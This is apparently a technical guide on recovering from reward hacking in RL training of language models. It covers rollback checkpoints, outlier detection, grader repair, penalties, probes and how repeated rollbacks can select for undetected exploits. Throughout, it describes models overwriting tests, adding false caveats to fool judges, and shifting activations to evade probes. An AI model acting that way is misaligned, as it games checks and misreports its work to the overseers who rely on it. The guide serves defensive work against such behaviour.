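Without a drift penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so *d* grew roughly in proportion to the steps. If quality peaked at step 240, any checkpoint between about steps 190 and 300 would keep at least 97% of the gain, so the team doesn't have to find the exact peak. If it is unsure, going back somewhat too far is safer than not going back far enough, because stopping at half the peak distance loses much less of the gain than going to twice that distance.

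Later work supports the general shape of the curve more than the exact formula. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods that train a policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. The formula had half the error of a curve quadratic in KL divergence, but a curve quadratic in *d* fitted about as well as the formula. That curve also rises and then falls, so there is a peak even if the logarithm is wrong.

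KL divergence alone can't locate the peak in a new run. Gao and colleagues found that policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence. But *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), which studies an RL method that encourages varied output, reports that a model with 2.8 billion parameters over-optimized severely at divergences similar to those at which models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion didn't immediately collapse. To use the formula, a team would have to fit it to independent quality scores from its own checkpoints, and those scores usually show the peak directly.

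More preference data also seems to raise the peak only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the largest gain in true quality grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises that square root by only 40%. Their experiments selected or reweighted finished answers and didn't train a policy, so they are more direct evidence of what a reward model can support than of how an RL run will behave.

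Even with a repaired reward model, true quality will eventually peak and then fall as training continues. One experiment in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) repeatedly updated a reward model that learned only from an expert model's numerical scores. Each update brought the reward model back into line with the expert, but the policy over-optimized it again within 200 steps. After a rollback for gradual over-optimization, a team therefore has to keep measuring true quality and should expect to stop the run again.

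Gao and colleagues warn that their formula may break down if a model deliberately manipulates the reward or suddenly changes its behaviour. The formula is a poor guide for a model that has just learned to rewrite its tests. In that case, quality may peak immediately before the exploit spreads, and the decision rule is more useful.

### Stopping when answers become unusual

A team that can detect over-optimization during training can stop near the peak instead of rolling back later. Miao, Ding and colleagues tried this in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), using a measure of how unusual a model's answers had become. They trained a reward model to ignore features of an answer that don't help predict human preferences. This reward model represents each answer as a point in a high-dimensional space, and hacked answers tended to lie far from the answers the policy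 gave before RL.

The researchers measured this distance relative to the ordinary spread in each direction, which gives the Mahalanobis distance. They flagged an answer if the original policy would be very unlikely to produce one at least that far away, for example with a probability below 1%. The share of flagged answers is the Mahalanobis outlier probability, or MOP. If the method's assumptions hold, the original policy's MOP is about 1% at that cutoff, and a much larger share suggests reward hacking.

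In the early-stopping experiment, Miao and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B with a standard reward model and used the MOP to decide when to stop. GPT-4 compared the answers on two sets of prompts, AlpacaFarm and Anthropic-Helpful. Early stopping did substantially better than ordinary training with the same reward model. It also did better than training with a KL penalty, which they say restricts the policy too much.

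This is useful evidence that stopping in time can preserve quality, but other teams can't copy the procedure directly because the description of the experiment doesn't include the MOP level that triggered the stop or the step where it happened. GPT-4 also labelled the hacked answers used to validate the MOP, so the measure and the final evaluation could miss the same problems.

A team could also calculate the MOP for each saved checkpoint after a run has stopped, and start with the latest one before the MOP increased. It would still have to check that checkpoint's quality, because an unusual answer can be good and a report with one extra stock sentence may not look unusual.

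### Testing a candidate

Before resuming, the team should test the chosen checkpoint and its neighbours on the same problems, because the comparison can help reveal a temporary lull in cheating like the one Wu and Tang observed. The test for the known exploit needs enough rollouts to detect the rate that matters, which is about 3,000 for a rate of 0.1%. The team should also test for related exploits and include tasks in which the model can see how a grader will score it.

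A clean checkpoint must also perform well, and the training reward is a poor measure of that. *What Broke & Why* describes a search agent whose reward stayed at 0.50 while the share of answers that exactly matched the correct one fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. For coding, the team can use hidden tests and have people check a sample. For written answers, it could use a panel of judges, as Mahmoud and colleagues did, and give credit only when all of them agree.

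All candidate checkpoints should go through the same evaluation after the run stops, because scores logged during training may not be comparable. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), a study of models that edit clothing in photographs, found that one judge failed 3% of its checklist items at iteration 40 and 15% at iteration 60. The paper concluded that the judge was giving different verdicts on images of similar quality.

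Choosing the highest score also favours a lucky checkpoint. In *Autorubric* (2026), step 25 had the best score of ten checkpoints, 0.795 on 81 validation prompts, and the score fell to 0.629 by step 45. The paper cautions that these repeated measurements don't independently confirm the choice. If scores on individual prompts have a standard deviation of 0.3 and all ten checkpoints are equally good, the highest average will be about 0.05 too high by chance, assuming independent errors. The drop to 0.629 is much larger than that, but smaller differences between nearby checkpoints could be noise, so the team should retest its choice on new problems. A drop in quality doesn't prove reward hacking. Here the training score fell too, which could mean that training had become unstable.

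When K is large, the team can also test how easily each candidate checkpoint relapses into reward hacking. It briefly trains a copy of each checkpoint with the original, flawed reward, then discards the copies. In the invented run, 40 steps would be enough to tell step 600 from step 550. This test can reveal a difference that sampling would miss, but at full batch size each trial takes almost as much compute as the 50 steps between checkpoints. Chance also affects when a model starts to exploit the flaw, so one trial per checkpoint may be misleading.

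### Recovering some of the discarded learning

Going back to step 550 discards 110 steps of updates, but the rollouts from those steps are still in the logs. The team can recover some of the lost progress by training the restored policy on the rollouts without reward hacking. This requires a method suited to old data, such as supervised fine-tuning on good solutions, because feeding old rollouts into PPO as if they were new can distort the updates.

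*Learning to Fold* (2026), an account of a prizewinning entry in a robotics competition, describes a similar practice. The developer trained for a while, returned to a checkpoint from a few days earlier, and continued from there on all the data collected since, including data from the newer checkpoints. The developer did this four times and found that it reliably helped when the policy had stopped improving. The aim was to escape mediocre habits rather than remove an exploit, and there was no controlled comparison, but the account shows that a restored policy can learn from data produced by later checkpoints.

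After reward hacking, a high reward isn't enough to show that a rollout is honest, so the team has to verify it. Khalifa and colleagues kept every solution that passed its tests, and as a result 1.2% of their fine-tuning data was cheating solutions. The invented run produced 28,160 rollouts between steps 550 and 660, and about 5,300 of them contain the false caveat. A filter that misses 5% of these would leave about 265 among some 23,000 honest rollouts, or 1.1%. That is close to the 1.2% that led two of Khalifa and colleagues' models to cheat in most of their attempts.

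Using only rollouts from steps 551 to 600 would be safer. Those steps produced 12,800 rollouts with about 24 false caveats, and the same filter would leave one or two of them. The team would recover less, but the rollouts it gives up come from the period when exploitation was spreading fastest. In this run, the team could also train on the code without the reports, since the code doesn't contain the exploit.

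Even a perfect filter may not remove all the risk. The step 655 policy adds caveats to about nine in ten reports, and its honest reports may share other features with those. Khalifa and colleagues' experiment shows the danger of cheats that get past a filter, but it doesn't show whether honest rollouts can also pass on the tendency. A relapse test can help here too. The team trains one copy of the step 550 policy on the selected rollouts, leaves another copy as it was, and then trains both briefly with the old judge. If the first copy returns to the exploit sooner in repeated trials, the team should discard those rollouts and resume from step 550.

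## What has to change before training resumes?

Before training resumes, the team has to fix the flaw that let the exploit earn reward. A rollback leaves that flaw in place, so a run that resumes unchanged will usually learn the exploit again. The team can remove the cause by correcting the grader or dropping the faulty tasks. Reducing their weight or strengthening penalties often only delays the exploit. Its timing varies so much between runs that a delay is easy to mistake for a fix.

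### Why a restart was enough for PaLM

Restarting did solve the sudden jumps in loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) during the pretraining of PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter language model from 2022. The loss spiked on about 20 occasions, according to *COPUS* (2026). Each time, Google went back to a checkpoint about 100 steps before the spike. It then skipped the 200 to 500 batches of data from just before and during the spike, according to *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2023). The skipped batches caused no spikes when Google later trained the model on them, so the data caused a spike only when the model was in a particular state.

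A flawed reward doesn't depend on that kind of coincidence. In the invented run, the judge gives higher scores to answers with false caveats on every task, so if the team skipped the tasks from steps 551 to 660, the policy would learn the same habit on other tasks. Skipping tasks helps only if the flaw is limited to particular tasks, and those have to stay out until someone repairs them.

Even for loss spikes, skipping data doesn't always work. In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026), researchers skipped every batch whose loss was more than seven standard deviations from its recent level and restored the optimizer's earlier state, but the spikes came back later. The researchers suspect that the cause was instability in the model's weights and the optimizer's state, and that skipping batches didn't fix it.

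### How much the timing varies between runs

*SimHack*, by researchers at the University of Illinois and Google, has the best evidence on how long a flaw can go unexploited. It covers 325 RL runs, with about 19.3 million rollouts, on programming problems with one of two loopholes. In most runs, the model could overwrite the function that tested its code. In the others, it could earn full reward by handling only the examples shown in the prompt. The runs used 33 recipes, each a combination of a starting model, an order of problems and settings such as the learning rate. Onset here means a 50% exploitation rate.

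The researchers ran each of eight recipes ten times with a 4-billion-parameter model. They used the median onset in five runs to predict the median in the other five, and repeated this for 100 random splits. They also made predictions with a simulator fitted only to ten runs of a smaller model.

| Recipe | Error using five real runs | Error using the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Lower learning rate | 0% | 0% |
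| Random order, version 1 | 16.9% | 13.3% |
| Random order, version 2 | 27.9% | 13.8% |
| Problems most prone to hacking first | 27.4% | 7.9% |
| Problems most prone to hacking last | 44.5% | 18.1% |
| Easy problems first | 8.8% | 9.5% |
| 32 attempts per problem instead of 16 | 40.3% | 19.3% |
| 64 attempts per problem | 22.3% | 8.5% |
| Average | 23.5% | 11.3% |

The middle column shows how much repeated runs of one recipe differ. The median of five runs differed from the median of another five by nearly a quarter on average, and single runs would vary more. The zeros in the top row probably mean that no run with the lower learning rate reached 50%, because the researchers recorded the last step as the onset in such cases. Excluding that recipe, the averages are 26.9% and 12.9%.

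The simulator keeps three probabilities for each problem: that the model solves it, hacks it or does neither. At each simulated step, it draws outcomes for the scheduled problems and updates the probabilities, roughly as follows:

new probabilities ∝ α × old probabilities + β

The values of α and β depend on the outcomes just drawn. α strengthens or weakens existing tendencies, and β adds new ones, so a successful hack on one problem can make hacking more likely on others. The researchers simulate each recipe 100 times, which probably explains part of the simulator's advantage over five real runs. The simulator was hardly better at predicting early onsets, which matter most for caution. Its error in predicting the point by which 20% of runs have started hacking was 7.9%, compared with 8.3% for the real runs. But it needs much less compute. The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours in total,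 while a single run of the larger model took about 49.

The researchers then used the simulator to choose four new orderings of the problems and trained real models with them, leaving the loophole in place. On average, hacking came to dominate 96.6% later than with four standard orderings. Before that point, the models also gave honest correct answers 4.7% more often in relative terms.

A rerun with no reward hacking doesn't show that the flaw is gone. Suppose a team gives its repair a 50% chance of having worked, and an unrepaired run would get through the test without hacking one time in three. One clean test raises the chance that the repair worked to only 75%, and three independent clean tests would raise it to about 96%. If the team also reorders the tasks or lowers the learning rate when it resumes, even three clean tests are hard to interpret, because either change could delay the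 exploit by itself.

### Correcting the grader

Once the team knows which component the model exploited, the best repair is usually to correct that component's grader. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, describes RL experiments that used its grading software as the reward. On search tasks, the agent learned to produce outputs that overwhelmed the language-model judge, which then wrongly accepted them. The developers added a check on output style, the same for every task, and report that it prevented further reward hacking in follow-up experiments.

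*Gaia2* also tests its grader directly. It alters a correct sequence of actions, sometimes in ways that should leave it correct and sometimes in ways that should make it wrong, and checks whether the grader judges each version correctly. The team in the invented run could do the same with reports. A false caveat about thoroughly tested code should lower the mark, however it is worded. If the code has a real gap, a report that admits it should score higher than one that hides it. A judge that only penalizes the stock sentence would pass the original examples but fail these tests.

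Testing the grader before training can also show which problems to expect. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) built seven faulty graders, measured their errors on prepared cases and then trained a 4-billion-parameter policy against each. One of the two measurements that predicted which of four patterns of behaviour a run would show was the direction of the grader's errors, meaning whether it leaned towards wrong passes or wrong failures. A team should therefore count the two kinds of error separately, since two graders with the same accuracy can affect training very differently.

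A stronger grader can help if the old one was misapplying sound instructions. Mahmoud and colleagues checked their medical models on HealthBench, which was independent of the graders used in training. With the weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, the score peaked at 0.293 at step 200, so a team that stopped checking there would have seen nothing wrong. By step 450 the model had lost a quarter of its gain. With the stronger and much more expensive GPT-OSS-120B, the score was still rising at the final checkpoint, where it reached 0.316.

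Some repairs also need correctness labels that come from a source other than the reward. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows that there are limits to how well anyone can detect or selectively correct hacking using only a faulty grader's feedback. It proposes auditing some responses for correctness and using the resulting labels to adjust the training updates. In simple simulated decision problems, this reduced hacking and increased correctness.

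### Removing or replacing tasks

If the flaw is in particular environments, the team can remove them until they pass a new review, as Anthropic required after its April freeze. The most damaging tasks aren't always those where the model hacks most often. *SimHack* looked for problems whose hacks spread to other problems, and its top-ranked example was a program that returned memorized answers for a few inputs and zero for everything else. Such programs were rarer than ordinary wrong answers that happened to pass the visible examples, but they eventually dominated.

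Task difficulty also matters. *Kevin* (2025), a project that trained models to write fast GPU code, found that hacks often emerge when tasks are too hard for the model. A hacked program may then be the only attempt in its group to earn a reward, so the update strongly reinforces it. The developers switched to a more capable starting model and gave zero reward to any answer that used ready-made PyTorch functions.

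A team resuming from a checkpoint can't easily switch models, but it can add easier tasks. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) tested this on coding problems where the model could overwrite its tests. Without a monitor, the model learned to hack in every run on hard problems and in 60% of runs on an easier set of the same size, where hacking began about 70 steps later on average. Extending the runs on the easy set from 400 to 800 steps changed little.

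In *SimHack*, putting easy problems first made hacking start earlier. This is compatible with Wong and colleagues' result, because they replaced hard problems while *SimHack* only postponed them. Easy-first ordering concentrates the hard problems late in the run, when there are few honest successes to reinforce instead of a hack. A 60% failure rate is still high, so easier tasks should be used alongside a repaired grader, not instead of one.

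### Lowering a component's weight

Reducing the weight of the exploited component takes one line of code, but it may achieve little. When the attempts in a group differ only in the caveat, dividing by the spread of their rewards cancels the weight, as in the first section's group of eight.

The weight matters more when attempts also differ in other ways. Suppose test scores have a spread of 0.10 within each group, as before, and the team halves the weight of the honesty mark. When 1% of reports contain caveats, the advantage of a report with a caveat over a plain one falls from 3.7 to 2.0. When half of them do, it falls only from 1.8 to 1.4. Reports with caveats keep an advantage in both cases, so they still become more common. This fits the experiments with planted flaws, where a smaller bonus delayed hacking but didn't prevent it.

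A weight of zero removes the incentive, but it also removes any training in honest reporting. *IR³* (2026) instead proposes estimating the reward as a sum of features, separating the exploited ones from the rest, and dropping, penalizing or capping only those. This depends on separating the features correctly, and in the invented run, the feature "mentions untested cases" also occurs in honest reports.

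### Strengthening the drift penalty

Roitman's textbook recipe for fixing reward hacking is to return to an earlier checkpoint, double the coefficient of the drift penalty, and add the exploit to the reward model's negative examples. He cites no experiment to support it.

A short calculation shows how unpredictable the doubling could be. If the penalty is β times the total KL divergence over a whole report, training pushes the policy towards

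odds of the exploit = odds under the reference policy × exp(extra reward ÷ β)

If a reference policy writes the caveat in one report in 31,000, the extra reward is 0.40 and β is 0.05, the rate would settle at about 9%. Doubling β would reduce it to 0.2%. But in the first section's example, also from Roitman, the penalty uses the average per token. For a 200-token report, that makes the effective β 200 times smaller, so the caveat would end up in practically every report even with β doubled.

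A stronger KL penalty also limits legitimate learning. In *ODIN* (2024), which studied models that earned reward by writing longer answers, a larger KL weight prevented excessive length, but the answers stayed closer to the starting model's and did worse in comparisons. *Gradient Regularization Prevents Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* instead steers training towards regions where the reward changes less sharply with the weights, on the theory that the reward model is more accurate there. In its experiments, this worked better than a KL penalty and prevented the policy from hacking a language-model judge on mathematics tasks.

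### Penalizing the exploit directly

The third part of Roitman's recipe applies only to a reward model that learns from examples. For a judge that follows written instructions, the nearest equivalent is to describe the exploit in those instructions. In both cases, some positive examples should contain true caveats. If every negative example contains a caveat and no positive one does, the grader may learn to punish all caveats, including true ones, and the policy will then learn to hide real gaps.

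*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a more systematic version. One model searches for exploits in a fixed reward model while another, the auditor, learns to recognize them. The auditor then reduces the reward for suspicious answers during training. Unlike a list of negative examples, which is limited to exploits somebody has already seen, this could cover exploits that the failed run never found.

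The team can also subtract a fixed amount from the reward of each rollout that a detector flags. Khalifa and colleagues compared several remedies on Qwen2.5-7B, the model most susceptible to cheating in their study. All of them kept hacking below 20%, but only two, penalizing hacks and removing the cheating examples before RL, preserved the model's honest performance. The penalty has to be large enough that cheating earns less reward on average than an honest attempt. Wong and colleagues calculate that with a detector that is 90% accurate and makes random errors, a hack would earn 0.8 on average and an honest attempt about 1.25. These averages account for the model solving only about 35% of the problems and the detector wrongly penalizing some of its solutions.

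Real detectors make systematic errors, and training against one can teach a model to evade it.

A team that rolls back has an unusual advantage because it can use the outputs of the failed run. Wong and colleagues used such outputs from three runs of Qwen3-4B to train a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. They then repeated the three runs with the same random seeds, which mainly set the order of the training data, but this time trained against the probe. None of the three learned to hack. In seven runs with new seeds, the probe still suppressed hacking, but the model's internal activity shifted in a way that lowered the probe's scores, which did not happen with the original seeds.

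Wong and colleagues consider this method probably too expensive for most production training, because building the probe requires complete failed runs. A team that has just rolled back has already paid for most of that training. To rely on this result, it should keep the data order the same. Even then, three small runs that restarted from the beginning are weak evidence for how a large run would behave when resumed in the middle.

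### What repeated rollbacks select for

A detector can also trigger rollbacks without affecting the reward. The policy then learns nothing from detection, because the rollback removes the updates that led to the exploit. A penalty, by contrast, lowers the reward of each flagged rollout, so the policy can learn from every batch which variants escape the detector.

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* uses a thought experiment to compare testing models with a detector and training against it. Suppose only 10% of training methods produce an aligned model, and a test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. A developer who discards each model that fails and tries another method will end up with an aligned model half the time. If the developer builds the test into the training objective, the chance may stay near 10%, because training can change a misaligned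 model just enough to pass. The example favors testing, partly because it assumes that the test is easy to evade. It also treats the methods as independent, though one commenter objects that they may succeed or fail together. The post includes a less favorable case, in which only 1% of methods work and aligned models are just twice as likely to pass, so the chance after testing is 2%.

Repeated rollbacks still select, though more weakly. Suppose a resumed run can turn out in three ways, with chances that depend on how good the repair was:

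| Outcome | Good repair | Poor repair |
|---|---|---|
| No exploit | 60% | 10% |
| An exploit that the detector catches | 30% | 80% |
| An exploit that the detector misses | 10% | 10% |
| Chance that a run which passes has a hidden exploit | 14% | 50% |

If the team initially thinks a good and a poor repair are equally likely, a run that passes at the first attempt has a 22% chance of containing a hidden exploit. If the run passes only after three rollbacks with the same repair, the detector's result is the same, but the chance is 44% because the failures make a poor repair more likely.

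Rolling back within one run carries a further risk that starting from scratch avoids. Each rollback keeps all the training before a checkpoint that the detector passed. An exploit the detector misses survives in that checkpoint and can keep growing each time training resumes, while the rollbacks remove the exploits it catches. If the team also adjusts the reward until the alarms stop, it starts to select by hand for exploits the detector misses, as a penalty for triggering the detector would do automatically.

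The team should therefore keep a separate detector in reserve and not use it to trigger rollbacks, set rewards or choose between repairs. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post on validation, likewise argues that some measures are more useful in reserve than in training. In the example with a 44% risk, suppose the reserve detector catches 70% of hidden exploits and wrongly flags 5% of clean runs. A pass would lower the risk to about 20%.

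A second language-model judge may be too similar to the one already in use to serve as a reserve check. In Wong and colleagues' experiment, a judge's accuracy fell by 43% as the policy learned to evade it. The accuracy of three other judges fell by 30% to 34% on the same outputs, although the policy had never trained against them. A better reserve check would use different evidence, for example by having people compare reports with the code. This check also loses some of its value each time the team rejects a run because of it, so the team should use it at a few planned points, not at every step.

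### Checking the resumed run

The short runs from step 600 that helped to identify the faulty judge can also test the repaired one, this time with three runs for each judge. If the exploit spreads in all three runs with the old judge and in none with the new one, the difference is unlikely to be luck. If the judge made no difference and three of the six runs happened to relapse, there would be only a 1 in 20 chance that they were the three with the old judge.

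After training resumes from step 550, uses of the known exploit are easy to count, because a text search can cover all 256 rollouts in each step and a person can check the matches against the code. Three confirmed false caveats within 12 steps would be a reasonable threshold for an alarm. At the rate estimated for step 550, the chance of reaching that threshold in a given 12-step stretch is less than 1 in 6,000. If the flaw were still at full strength and the caveats spread as they did before, the alarm would come at about step 585, when the exploitation rate would still be below 0.2%.

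The team has to keep searching well past the point where the first run failed. In the original run, half of the reports contained caveats by step 640, 90 steps after step 550. Given the variation in *SimHack*, the team should keep up the extra checks for at least twice that long, to step 730, and resume them whenever the run reaches a harder set of tasks. Searching for the old wording isn't enough, because an exploit can disappear and return in another form, as it did for Wu and Tang. Every 25 steps or so, the team should compare the training reward with an independent measure of quality and read some of the highest-scoring rollouts.

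The tests should include tasks with no legitimate solution, to see what the model does when honest work can't earn a reward. After the security incidents of 2026, Anthropic added one such task to its pre-release tests, a deliberately misconfigured hacking exercise that can't be solved within the permitted scope. Its earlier audits hadn't led it to expect misalignment as severe as it found in those incidents, which is a good reason not to rely on ordinary evaluations after a rollback.

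### When to roll back again

The team should decide on its response before it resumes, because stopping becomes harder once the run has made new progress. The thresholds here suit the invented run and would need adjusting for another:

| Finding in the resumed run | Response |
|---|---|
| Three confirmed cases of the old exploit in 12 steps, and it still earns extra reward | Stop, repair the reward again and go back |
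| The old exploit appears but earns less than honest work | Continue, and stop if it becomes more common over the next 50 steps |
| A new exploit earns extra reward | Stop, and date its onset separately |
| The reward rises while independent quality falls in two checks in a row | Stop and look for the cause |
| The reserve detector finds something the usual one missed | Stop, and test the rollback point with the reserve detector too |

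If the same component fails twice, the team should remove it from the reward until someone redesigns it. Another patch might work, but two failures suggest that the team doesn't fully understand the flaw, and each further attempt makes a clean result less convincing. If the component scores honesty, training without it for a while is a real loss, but a smaller one than training the model to fake honesty.

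Stopping early means a second rollback discards less training. If an alarm went off at step 585 and the team returned to step 550, it would lose 35 steps, compared with 110 the first time. The team can therefore set a low alarm threshold and accept an occasional false alarm.
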